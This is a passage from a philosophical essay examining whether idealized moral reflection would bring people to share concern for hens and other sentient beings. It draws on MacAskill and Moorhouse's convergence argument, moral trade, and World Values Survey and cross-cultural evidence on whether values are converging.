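Ben could end his discomfort by giving up eggs, but it would be easier to persuade himself that hens feel very little, or to stop thinking about them. He might also speak impartially in public and privately look after himself, which is hypocritical but not inconsistent. Singer answered that keeping up a pretense is unpleasant, and that people who live only for their own pleasure often find it unsatisfying, though he admitted that this isn't true of everyone. Even someone who wants a larger purpose can find one that doesn't involve concern for hens.

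Blood donation shows that concern for strangers is possible. In Britain, more than a million people a year gave blood without being paid or meeting the patients. When the researcher Richard Titmuss asked thousands of donors why they had started, fewer than 2% gave reasons that sounded self-interested. Singer also pointed to contraception as proof that people needn't do what would spread their genes. But contraception lets people satisfy an evolved desire for sex without reproducing. Concern for distant strangers may not have such a strong desire behind it, and Singer himself advised caution here.

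If Ben is unmoved, realists can say he is ignoring a good reason. A defender of the preference view has to ask instead what Ben would want if he knew all the facts and vividly imagined the hens' lives. Experiments in which students learn about meat give some idea of what a little reflection does, but nobody has tested full reflection.

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret doubts that even idealized humans would care enough about sentient non-humans. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, an artificial intelligence would protect animals only as far as people would care about them on reflection. People tend to care most about those who resemble them, and have made animals suffer enormously for the sake of taste. Moret compares the proposal to a system that extrapolates only men's wishes and relies on men to care about everyone else. Moret proposes that the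 system take the interests of all sentient beings into account directly.

Someone who holds the preference view might welcome this proposal. If Street is right about pain, hens have attitudes too, and it isn't obvious why only human attitudes should count. But Ben can still ask why a hen's attitudes should affect what *he* has reason to do, which is the question the argument for universal concern was supposed to answer.

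### What it would mean for animals to flourish

Even if everyone came to want all sentient beings to flourish, they might disagree about what flourishing is. Suppose a breeder produced hens that had no urge to nest, perch or spread their wings, and were content in cages. These hens flourish if flourishing means feeling good or getting what you want, but not if it means living the kind of life that is natural for a hen.

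Singer told Hear This Idea that animals' lives should be "as pleasant and suitable to their nature as possible." A pleasant life usually suits an animal's nature, but a hen bred to be content in a cage would have a pleasant life that didn't suit hers, unless we say that the breeder has given her a new nature. Most people would hesitate to say that a contented slave was flourishing, which suggests that they care about more than contentment. But the comparison may not apply to the hen, because she couldn't learn about freedom and come to want it, as a slave could. Actual breeding hasn't made chickens content. Those raised for meat grow about three times as fast as in the 1950s and are probably in chronic pain for at least the last fifth of their lives.

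Wild animals can't all flourish in the sense of living their natural lives, because a leopard has to kill impalas to live its own. The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that the amount of suffering in nature each year is "beyond all decent contemplation." If only feelings matter, there is a case for reducing this suffering, perhaps even for ending predation. If living naturally matters too, a leopard that eats from a bowl has lost something, and perhaps an impala that never needs to run has as well.

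Singer accepts that intervening in nature could be justified in theory, but only by safe and reliable methods. Ecosystems are hard to predict, and bringing wolves back to Yellowstone affected many other species. He adds that many people also value the idea of nature running without human management. Better ecology could settle whether an intervention would work safely, but not how much weight to give that value. The disagreement could also become much larger if people could spread wild animals to other planets. Some would be delighted to see life flourish there, while Moret thinks that it could lead to suffering on an astronomical scale.

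A third dispute is about numbers. Suppose a farmer can keep one of two flocks of hens, and we can measure how good each hen's life is for her, where zero is a life that is neither good nor bad.

| | Number of hens | Value of each life | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flock | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Large flock | 3,000 | 4 | 12,000 | 4 |

The large flock has more total welfare, and the small flock has more per hen. Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* that judging by the total can lead to what he called the repugnant conclusion, that for any number of excellent lives, some much larger number of lives barely worth living would be better. Judging by the average avoids this but has other odd results, such as counting against adding a hen whose life would be good if the other hens' lives are better.

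Killing complicates the choice. Singer thinks that killing a person with plans for the future wrongs them in a way that we can't wrong most animals, and he considers the painless killing of animals a more controversial question than their suffering. If only total happiness matters, a farmer could painlessly kill a happy hen and replace her with an equally happy one without any loss. Anna might think that the first hen had lost everything. Her sister might prefer the large flock, with regular replacements, because more hens would get to enjoy life. They could disagree about which flock to keep even if they agreed about how every hen felt.

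## Why reflection may leave people apart

Anna and her sister might agree about how every hen feels and still disagree about which flock to keep. If many disagreements like theirs remain after reflection, people could all come to care about sentient beings and still want very different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the fullest case for expecting this in *Convergence and Compromise*, which the research organization Forethought published in August 2025. They ask what people would come to value if they had far more wealth, knowledge and time to think, and could take advice from AI systems wiser than any human.

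They doubt that most people with power would both understand what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to bring it about. The motivation they mean is a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. If Anna would keep campaigning for hens after learning that something else did more good, she cares about hens but lacks this motivation. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay expected such convergence. These readers thought that even a dictator of the whole world would, under good conditions, probably work out what is valuable, come to care about it and mostly achieve it.

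### An argument that covers realism and anti-realism

The central argument of MacAskill and Moorhouse doesn't depend on whether moral realism is true:

1. Either some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are, or none do.
2. If some do, the correct view will probably strike most people as alien, and many of them won't act on it.
3. If none do, nothing draws people who start from different values to the same place.
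4. So widespread, accurate and motivating agreement is unlikely either way.

To illustrate the second premise, suppose it is true that the best future consists of countless tiny minds, each feeling a moment of bliss. If moral judgments necessarily motivate people, those who suspect that the truth would require them to give up a lot may prefer not to learn it, just as many people would rather not hear a lecture on how much they ought to give to charity. If people can make moral judgments without being motivated by them, they may accept the truth and carry on as before, like Ben, who agrees that the cages are wrong but keeps buying the same eggs.

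MacAskill and Moorhouse still think that convergence is more likely if realism is true, because something about the world might then lead different beings to the same view. The arguments for the correct view could be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or having a good experience could incline people to believe that it is good. The weakest part of the premise is the claim that the truth would seem alien. Realists hold that moral truths don't depend on what people want, but those truths could still be close to what people want. If Skarsaune is right that pleasure is good and that evolution led people to value what they enjoy, human values are already roughly correct in many cases.

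The third premise concerns subjectivism, in the simplest version of which what is good by your lights is whatever you now prefer. Accurate convergence would then require everyone else to come to share your present preferences. That won't happen, partly because people want things for themselves. Ben minds his own hunger much more than a stranger's, and the stranger minds hers much more than Ben's.

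Under idealizing subjectivism, people might still agree once they had improved their attitudes. Agreement would be more likely if one way of improving attitudes were correct for everyone. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct, and that doubt leaves them no obvious reason to follow an official procedure instead of the one they prefer. Each person then separately faces Carlsmith's problem of choosing a procedure.

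Yudkowsky has explained why values might be harder to bring together than beliefs. If an engineer wrongly believes that a bridge will hold, the bridge may collapse and reveal the mistake. Nothing similar happens to someone who values the wrong thing, because reality doesn't "hit back." He made this point to explain why an AI system that behaves well in familiar situations might end up with terrible goals once it reflects. Carlsmith, in an essay about who could be trusted to steer the future, asks which part of this reasoning doesn't apply to humans. People also start with conflicting motives, and how they resolve them may depend on small details. Humans start much closer to one another than to an AI system, but Carlsmith asks how much closer they would have to be for their values to converge.

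The third premise doesn't account for every anti-realist view, however. If Korsgaard's argument about valuing humanity succeeded, the requirements of agency would make people's values converge even without independent moral truths, and the premise would be false. The argument therefore depends on how strong the objections to Kantian constructivism are.

### Two utilitarians who want different futures

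A free parameter is an ethical question that facts and consistency leave open, so reflective people may answer it differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who both become classical utilitarians, who believe that only total happiness minus suffering matters. This is far more agreement than most optimists expect, but to want the same future, the two would also have to agree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best.

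Suppose Anna and Ben have each spent a very long time thinking. They have enough energy to run either a thousand large minds, which enjoy something like music and friendship, or a million small minds, which feel a simple glow of pleasure. Anna thinks a large mind's experience is worth 5,000 times as much as a small mind's, while Ben thinks it is worth 100 times as much.

| | Number of minds | Value of each to Anna | Anna's total | Value of each to Ben | Ben's total |
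|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large minds | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Small minds | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |

Anna wants the large minds, and thinks Ben's plan would achieve a fifth as much as hers. Ben wants the small minds, and thinks Anna's plan would achieve a tenth as much as his. Both may know everything about how the two kinds of mind work, including how strongly each kind wants its experience to continue. A realist can say that one ratio is correct, even if nobody can find it. If no ratio is correct, it is hard to see what mistake either of them has made.

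They might try to settle the matter by looking for something that all pleasures share and measuring how much of it each mind has. Parfit doubted that such a thing exists. He compared pleasures as different as quenching a strong thirst, solving a hard puzzle and learning that your child is happy, and found nothing distinctive that they all shared.

Another suggestion is to measure how strongly an experience attracts the person having it. Everyone could then aim for the most attractive states of mind, whether or not realism is true. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this interesting but insufficient. Many people value intense exercise and sad films, which are unpleasant in some ways, and an experience can produce a craving in someone who doesn't think it valuable. Anna could also accept the measurements and deny that attraction is what matters.

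They also can't just ask someone who has had both experiences. A bat can't find out what it is like to be a human without ceasing to be a bat, and a large mind might be unable to feel a small mind's pleasure as the small mind does.

Shared biology does more to align people's preferences about familiar experiences than about unfamiliar ones. Nearly everyone prefers a warm bath to a burn, and people who have been in love usually say it meant more to them than a pleasant lunch. But human brains can have only a tiny fraction of the experiences that might be possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that expecting shared human preferences to lead people to the same best experience is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. The comparison is convincing if people have to choose exactly the same experience, but disagreement is less worrying if many different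 experiences are nearly as good as the best.

Even people who agreed completely about happiness would have other questions to settle. Those who aren't utilitarians have to decide whether anything besides welfare matters, and how much of one good is worth giving up for another. Someone who thinks the tenth beautiful forest adds less value than the first has to decide how much less, and how much the hundredth adds.

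### Choices about how to reflect

Reflection requires choices that people can make differently. They have to decide which of their conflicting attitudes to give up, how much they care about being consistent, and how much weight to give intuitions about cases relative to simple principles. They may also differ about which arguments are persuasive and how far from their present values they are willing to go. Clara faced several of these choices at once when she had to give up one of her three judgments about the suit and the two children.

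The choice between simplicity and intuition may seem to have a right answer, since scientists have done well by preferring simple theories. In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao explains what could justify this preference. If two students hand in exactly the same essay, they probably wrote it together, because a single cause makes the match likely, while two separate causes would make it an incredible coincidence.

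Zhao applies the same reasoning to ethics. Suppose ten kinds of act seem wrong, such as injuring people and breaking promises. If a separate duty governed each kind, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of wrong and permissible, only one of which has all ten acts wrong. If instead a single feature, such as causing suffering, settled every case, and there were 20 candidates for that feature, there would be at most 20 combinations. If the combinations on each theory are equally likely, the chance of our judgments is about 1 in 20 on the single-feature theory and 1 in 1,024 on the separate-duties theory. So unless the simple theory was much less plausible to begin with, it is more likely to be true. It may even be worth accepting if it conflicts with a few of our judgments, since those could be mistaken.

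This reasoning works only if there is a moral truth for the theories to match. In Zhao's view, people who deny that such a truth exists, such as error theorists and many expressivists, may have no good reason to prefer simple theories to their intuitions. Suppose one expressivist simplifies her values until she is a utilitarian, and another keeps a long list of separate duties. They have reflected differently, and neither has to be wrong. Subjectivists have the same problem if they think reflection makes moral claims true.

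People do share some habits of reflection. Hardly anyone likes discovering that two of their firm convictions contradict each other, and most people distrust a judgment they made in a rage. These habits rule out some conclusions, but Clara still had three consistent options, and people who all dislike contradictions could choose differently among them.

### Agreement that holds only for means

People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement doesn't show that people's values are nearly the same. For example, some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that it feels good, and others think it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Both groups would want to cure malaria, even if neither thought health was good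 in itself.

The agreement may disappear once people can get what they ultimately want more directly. The first group might create lives of unbroken bliss, in which nobody wants much, while the second might create lives full of ambitions and achievements. Each group would think the other had wasted most of what it had. Today's technology can't produce either kind of life, so the two groups rarely have to notice how much they disagree.

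The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines all follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland. Farther on, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. They learned from the same ordinary cases, which don't show where their principles would lead in extreme ones.

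Carlsmith's own example is a disagreement between two kinds of utilitarian. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care only, or mainly, about reducing suffering. They often have similar habits of thought and read the same blogs, and both would want to remove the cages. But given unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer it empty.

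Outward agreement can also hide differences in what people ultimately value. Someone who expresses very unusual moral views risks losing friends and business partners, so people have a reason to say what others say. After a while, many of them come to believe it. If that pressure eased, more of the differences might show.

Agreement about means still matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups that each list improvements in order of priority, starting with easily curable diseases and extreme poverty. The lists may match for a very long way, so the groups could cooperate for centuries before reaching an item they disagree about. That cooperation wouldn't mean they had come to want the same things.

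### Reflection as a random walk

Most people have done very little moral reflection, so the similarity of their present views isn't strong evidence that they would still agree if they reflected much more. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after each walks 10 meters in any direction, but over 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will take them far apart.

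MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a mathematical version in which people's views wander at random across a flat surface, and the average distance between any two of them grows with the square root of time. If Anna and Ben start at the same point and each take *n* steps of length 1 in random directions, they will typically end up about √(2*n*) apart, which is 14 after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. They separate more slowly than people who walk in straight lines, because they often double back, but the typical distance between them keeps growing.

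Reflection isn't just random. Good arguments and a shared dislike of pain may pull people toward the same conclusions. To see how much this matters, suppose that before each random step, Anna and Ben both move a certain percentage of the way toward the same fixed point.

| Steps each has taken | Typical distance apart with no pull | With a pull of 1% | With a pull of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
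| 100 | 14 | 9.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 141 | 10 | 3.2 |

With even a 1% pull toward a shared point, two people never drift much more than about 10 steps apart on average. The same pull would bring them together if they started a thousand steps apart. So the random walk shows what would happen if nothing pulled people the same way, but not whether anything does. And if Anna's temperament draws her to one point and Ben's draws him to another, they will end up roughly as far apart as those two points.

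Shared biology probably gives people with ordinary human brains some tendency towards similar values. MacAskill and Moorhouse think technology could weaken that tendency. Some people might stay as they are, while others might enhance their bodies, or run their minds on computers and then redesign those minds. People might also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. After enough of this, two people who were once much alike might have little in common.

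MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore doubt the popular view that humans would agree with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. They think anything strong enough to produce the agreement they mean will probably work on other kinds of minds too. That is reasonable if the agreement has to be very precise. But a human brain and a human childhood may be enough to produce rougher agreement, such as that torture is bad.

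### People who don't want to follow their reflective selves

Even if everyone's reflective self wanted the same things, people might not act on those wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of buying your partner a birthday present. You might suspect that after countless years of careful thought, you could no longer justify caring more about your partner than about anyone else, and would spend the money on strangers. Most people would buy the present anyway. They might see a self that disapproved as an alien creature, much as ordinary Joe saw galaxy Joe.

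Other people would agree to reflect only within limits. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone with firm religious or environmental convictions might use a brilliant AI adviser to serve those convictions without asking it to test them. Two people with different convictions could each reflect in this way for a very long time without their values becoming more alike.

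The reflective self might explain its reasons and still fail to persuade, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might come to understand it if he lived in the modern world for long enough, but he would first have to want to do that.

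This problem about motivation matters less if the question is only what is good for people. According to idealizing subjectivism, what is good for Ben depends on what his improved self would want, whether or not Ben ever listens. So people's reflective selves could all agree even if people ignored them. The problem matters more to someone who hopes that reflection will improve the lives of hens, because people would have to act on what their reflective selves would want.

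Wealth might make people more willing to give to others. Most people get less out of each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but a dollar can do about as much good for others whether it is the first they give or the millionth. Suppose a woman values spending *x* million dollars on herself at 10 ln *x*, and values giving away *y* million at *y*. Another million spent on herself is then worth about 10/*x* to her, while another million given away is worth 1, so she keeps her first 10 million and gives away the rest. With 20 million, she gives away half. With a billion, she gives away 99%. People in a very rich society could therefore spend most of their money on others even if they cared about them only weakly.

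Selfish desires may not run out. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. But they reinvest much of the rest, and giving may be 20 to 50% of what they spend. So the figures don't show that great wealth leaves people selfish, but they also provide no evidence that it leads people to spend almost everything on others. Even someone who gives everything away may give it to a misguided cause.

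### How exact the agreement has to be

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even if Anna and Ben agreed about nearly everything else, their different ratings of large and small minds would matter a great deal, because they assume that good outcomes are a narrow target. They defend this assumption in the previous essay in their series, *No Easy Eutopia* (Forethought, 2025).

They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve. They measure value by asking which gambles would be worth taking. If a future is less than half as good as the best one, a coin toss between the best future and human extinction would be better than the lesser future for certain. They claim that only a narrow range of futures is mostly great, and that many that look wonderful fall far short.

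One such future is what they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live happily in our solar system and do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. There is no war, and animals hardly suffer. This sounds close to perfect, but some people think that twice as many good lives are always twice as good. On that view, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value possible, since humans could affect about 20 billion galaxies.

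The other main reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of five factors, such as how happy people are, how free they are and how they treat digital minds. If we multiply the scores, a future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 is worth only 0.1. If the scores are independent and uniformly random, the average future is worth 1/32, or about 0.03. A single mistake can then ruin an otherwise excellent future, as slavery would ruin a society that was rich, peaceful and well educated.

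But this result depends heavily on multiplying the scores. If we averaged the five scores instead, the future with one score of 0.1 would be worth 0.82. Multiplying makes sense for things that are worthless without each other, while averaging makes more sense for things that are good independently. Most people would probably use a mixture. How to combine the scores looks like another free parameter, so people might disagree about how narrow the target is.

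People also disagree about whether more is always better. Some might be content if their friends and family lived well and nothing terrible happened elsewhere. Forethought calls views like this easygoing and more demanding ones fussy, and argues that most plausible views are fussy once spelled out. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse allowed that some easygoing views are coherent and "not totally doomed." Moorhouse also stressed that a future with a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could still be far better than the world today, and that all the joy in it would be real.

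If slight differences in values could ruin everything, as the narrow-target assumption holds, people would have reason to fear even their own future selves. Carlsmith points out that reading a book or falling in love may slightly change someone's values. A person who took the worry to its limit would want to seize control of the world immediately, before that could happen. Carlsmith doesn't recommend this, and thinks many humans would make a decent future if they were in charge. The example is a good reason to doubt anyone who applies the assumption without limit, though it doesn't refute the assumption itself.

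For most purposes, people don't need to agree this precisely. Reflective people could all come to value the flourishing of every sentient being, as predicted, even if Anna and Ben never agreed about which minds to create. The free parameters in reflection threaten that prediction more. If Ben starts out indifferent to hens and prefers a way of reflecting that stays close to his present values, he may still be indifferent to them afterward. Carlsmith calls strong convergence among humans a "convenient" hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. That is too harsh on Smith and Singer, who argued for related claims, but it is fair to ask for evidence about what people do when they reflect.

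### Moral trade

People who never agree may still be able to help each other get what they want. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. Paul agrees to stop eating meat in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

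Similar deals could be much larger. Will MacAskill imagines a future in which some people mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems and others want to spread joy as widely as possible. If the first group looks after the Earth and the second settles distant galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such deals are the most likely route to a very good future, and that advanced AI could help by finding them and making contracts that nobody can break.

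But people can make moral trades without their values converging. After making the deal, Paul still thinks that animals don't matter, and he would go back to eating meat if Victoria stopped paying him. If he came to share her view, he would give up meat without being paid, and they would have no reason to trade. Widespread moral trade would therefore be evidence that people's values had stayed different.

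Trade also works badly for some disagreements. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods. Each has less to offer the other than to offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, because no act of worship would satisfy both Annie and Bob. The two utilitarians have the same problem, since both want to fill every galaxy with minds. But people who value different things can sometimes combine them. For example, those who care only about bliss and those who care mainly about wisdom might create beings that are both blissful and wise.

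Bargaining also allows threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she could threaten to mistreat many animals unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats and 99% on good things. If good and bad count equally, the result is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is a small loss. If the bad things are 100 times as bad as the good things are good, the result is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing.

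What people get from a bargain depends on what they can offer and what they can refuse. A few people who care deeply about animals might pay everyone else to treat animals better, and they wouldn't have to pay much if better treatment is cheap. But hens can't bargain for themselves. Anna could pay Ben to buy different eggs, though no one would make that offer if no one cared about the hens.

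## What surveys and history show about whether values are converging

If reflection draws people toward shared values, some convergence might already be visible, since people today have more schooling, more information and more contact with foreigners than their great-grandparents had. But it would be hard to attribute that convergence to reflection, because most people's values change without much of it. People grow up in a different generation, get richer, move to a city or copy their neighbors. Surveys and histories record the combined effect of these changes, so they can't confirm or refute a prediction about what people would want after very long thought. People who make that prediction often cite history as evidence, though, and we can still use these records to check whether it supports them.

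### Forty years of the World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has asked people around the world many of the same questions in seven rounds since 1981. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used it to test whether countries were becoming more alike. They analyzed the 40 questions about values that every round included, using answers from 406,185 respondents in the 76 countries that had taken part more than once. For each question, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them by country, and calculated the standard deviation of those averages, which measures how spread out they are. If values were converging, the spread would shrink from one round to the next.

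Differences between countries grew on 27 of the 40 questions. *Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) puts the overall increase at 28%. Countries moved apart most on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and on whether children should learn obedience. The spread rose by 141% for homosexuality and by 42% for obedience. In the early rounds, Western countries were only somewhat more permissive than the rest. Since then, Europe, Oceania and the Americas have become much more permissive, while the averages for Asia and Africa have stayed about the same.

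| Question | Earlier answers | Later answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is obedience an important quality in a child? (share who chose it) | Australia 39%, Pakistan 32% | Australia 18%, Pakistan 49% | From 7 points to 31 |
| Is divorce justifiable? (0 is never, 1 is always) | Australia 0.45, Pakistan 0.10 | Australia 0.74, Pakistan 0.15 | From 0.35 to 0.59 |
| Is homosexuality justifiable? (same scale) | Canada 0.49, Hong Kong 0.29 | Canada 0.74, Hong Kong 0.44 | From 0.20 to 0.30 |

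Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience. Canada and Hong Kong both became more accepting of homosexuality, but the gap between them grew by half because Canada changed faster. So countries can all move in the same direction without converging. But Canada's score can't go above 1, so Hong Kong could eventually catch up if it keeps becoming more accepting.

The divergence has slowed, which could mean that other countries are starting to catch up, or that the gap has stopped growing but will persist. In 33 countries with data from each of the last three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Since this compares the same countries over time, it suggests that the spread did not grow only because more varied countries joined the survey. Jackson and Medvedev found the same divergence among the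 18 countries that took part in at least five rounds.

Neighboring countries' values became more alike over the same period. Wealth was the best predictor of which countries shared values, but geography became a much better predictor than it had been. On a scale much like a correlation, the link between proximity and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first round to 0.35 in the last. South Korea's and Singapore's values are now closer to each other than to those of equally rich countries such as New Zealand and the Netherlands.

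Jackson and Medvedev point out that 40 questions don't cover everything people value, that the samples may miss groups such as indigenous peoples, and that these four decades may have been unusual. Each country counts equally regardless of population, so the results describe national averages and not typical pairs of people. Disagreement rose within some countries and fell within others. The worldwide comparison ends in 2022, though some places have newer interviews, such as the 2025 interviews from Greece in diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026).

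The questions that divided countries most are about how free people should be to break their group's rules on sex, family and death. The answers are weak evidence of whose welfare people think matters. Two people could agree that every being's suffering counts and still disagree about whether easier divorce reduces it.

### Wealth and schooling

The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart partly agreed with Karl Marx and many later writers, who expected economic development to make societies more alike. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) used three rounds of the same survey to study 65 societies with 75% of the world's population. As societies developed, they tended to become more tolerant, trusting and democratic in outlook. But a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past still influenced a country's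 values. According to Talhelm, Inglehart expected "parallel trajectories," with societies moving in the same direction and staying about as far apart as before.

*Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved toward values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. This shift isn't simply toward American values, since *Modernization's Challenge to Traditional Values*, a summary of the survey's findings, notes that Americans hold more traditional values than people in any other equally prosperous society. Jackson and Medvedev's results count against convergence more than Inglehart's prediction does, because they found that countries' values were growing further apart.

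Talhelm suggests that modernization sometimes reveals differences that poverty had hidden, because people who become richer can afford to live by the values they already have. In China, rice regions are more collectivist than wheat regions, possibly because growing rice in flooded fields required neighbors to share irrigation and labor, and growing wheat didn't. Between 1982 and 2020, income per person in China rose about a hundredfold, slightly faster in the rice provinces. Over the same period, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and signs of collectivism, such as three generations living together, rose from 0.18 to 0.38. If wealth made people individualists, the two kinds of region should have grown more alike.

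With only about 30 provinces, a rise of that size could easily be chance, and living arrangements are an indirect measure of values. But if the idea is right, it counts against the expectation that people will agree once they are rich and free enough to think about what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse predicted something similar for the far future, when people could pursue their ultimate aims more directly.

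Schooling might be a better stand-in for reflection than wealth. LSE's *Higher education linked to Western cultural values worldwide* (2026) describes a study by Cindel White and Michael Muthukrishna of nearly 270,000 people in 95 countries. In 70% of the countries, more educated people had values significantly closer to those of Americans. Education wasn't linked to values closer to those of China, Russia or India, and higher income and status weren't linked to Western values in the same way.

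An optimist could say that education teaches people to think, and that people who think come to value individual freedom. Muthukrishna thinks schools around the world still carry "the fingerprints of their Western origins," so they pass on Western values along with mathematics. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, because it compares people with different amounts of schooling and doesn't record what changed their minds. In *World Value Drift*, the economist Robin Hanson suspects that elites everywhere are closer to the Western trend than their compatriots, and that other people tend to follow elites eventually. If so, values could still converge, but because people imitate elites.

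### What sixty societies praise

People who disagree about divorce may still agree about something more basic. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. If the theory is right, every society should approve of seven kinds of behavior: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

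"Is It Good to Cooperate?" (2019) examined whether different societies consider seven kinds of behavior morally good: helping family, helping one's group, returning favors, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly, and respecting others' property. It used 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies from every part of the world. The paragraphs contained 962 moral judgments of these behaviors, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs showed that the Chuuk normally approved of respecting property.

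Two of the three people who rated the paragraphs were authors who knew what the theory predicted. The third didn't know, and at first agreed with them only moderately, and hardly at all about fairness. But the raters never disagreed about whether a moral view was favorable, only about whether a paragraph expressed one. A typical society's records mentioned four or five of the seven behaviors. So the study is better evidence that no society condemns these behaviors than that every society praises all of them. It is still strong evidence against the idea that moral codes can vary without limit.

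But this agreement does little to support the argument for universal concern. Curry and colleagues counted favoring one's own group, going to war to defend it and avenging a dead relative as examples of the seven behaviors. Two villages that both prize loyalty can still want conflicting things, because each favors its own members. These values also give people little reason to care about a hen, which can't return a favor or defend the village.

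Societies also differ over how far to take the values they share. Nearly everyone approves of some kind of payback, but only 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge in earlier research that Curry and colleagues review. In a separate sample of 168 societies, 90 considered it legitimate for a family to avenge its members, and 38 of those made it a duty.

The philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some disagreements about violence would survive reflection. Their main example was the "culture of honor" that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied in the American South, where many people thought a man should answer an insult, with force if necessary. In one experiment, an assistant bumped into white male students at the University of Michigan and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by 79% in the southerners and by 33% in the northerners.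 In another experiment, employers around the country received letters from an invented job applicant who said he had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée. Southern and western employers replied more warmly and helpfully than northern ones, but they were no more helpful than northern employers to an applicant who had stolen cars.

Doris and Plakias thought that northerners and southerners could agree on all the facts of such a fight and still judge it differently. That may be right, but the two groups may also disagree about what happens to a man who lets an insult pass. Nisbett and Cohen traced the southern norm to herders who had little law to protect their animals and needed a reputation for hitting back. Some southerners might give up the norm if they came to think that such a reputation no longer protected anyone, though the experiments don't show how many would.

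### Huemer's argument from the liberal trend

Forty years is a short time in the history of morals, and the longer record looks more favorable to convergence. Mackie treated the variety of moral codes as evidence against objective values. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Michael Huemer (2016) argues that moral codes are becoming more alike and that this is evidence for objective values.

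By liberalism, Huemer means treating people as moral equals, respecting the dignity of individuals, and opposing needless coercion and violence. Aristotle saw nothing wrong with waging war to capture slaves, and today slavery is illegal in every country. Medieval courts tortured suspects and could execute people for stealing cabbages. Until about a century ago, most democracies didn't let women vote. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and about half the world's countries had become democracies when Huemer was writing. In Europe, the yearly murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people in 1300 to about 3. The argument runs roughly as follows:

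1. Over the past few centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal on many different issues.
2. This happened too fast for genetic evolution to explain it, and it would be a great coincidence if a separate cultural cause had pushed each issue in the same direction.
3. If liberal values are correct and people can slowly learn moral truths, this trend is what we should expect.
4. So the trend is evidence that there are independent moral truths and that liberalism is close to them.

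The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Lincoln freed most American slaves partly to help win a war, but that doesn't explain why every other country abolished slavery too. Slavery may not have suited industrial economies, but Huemer replies that this doesn't explain why people also turned against torture and came to support votes for women during the same period.

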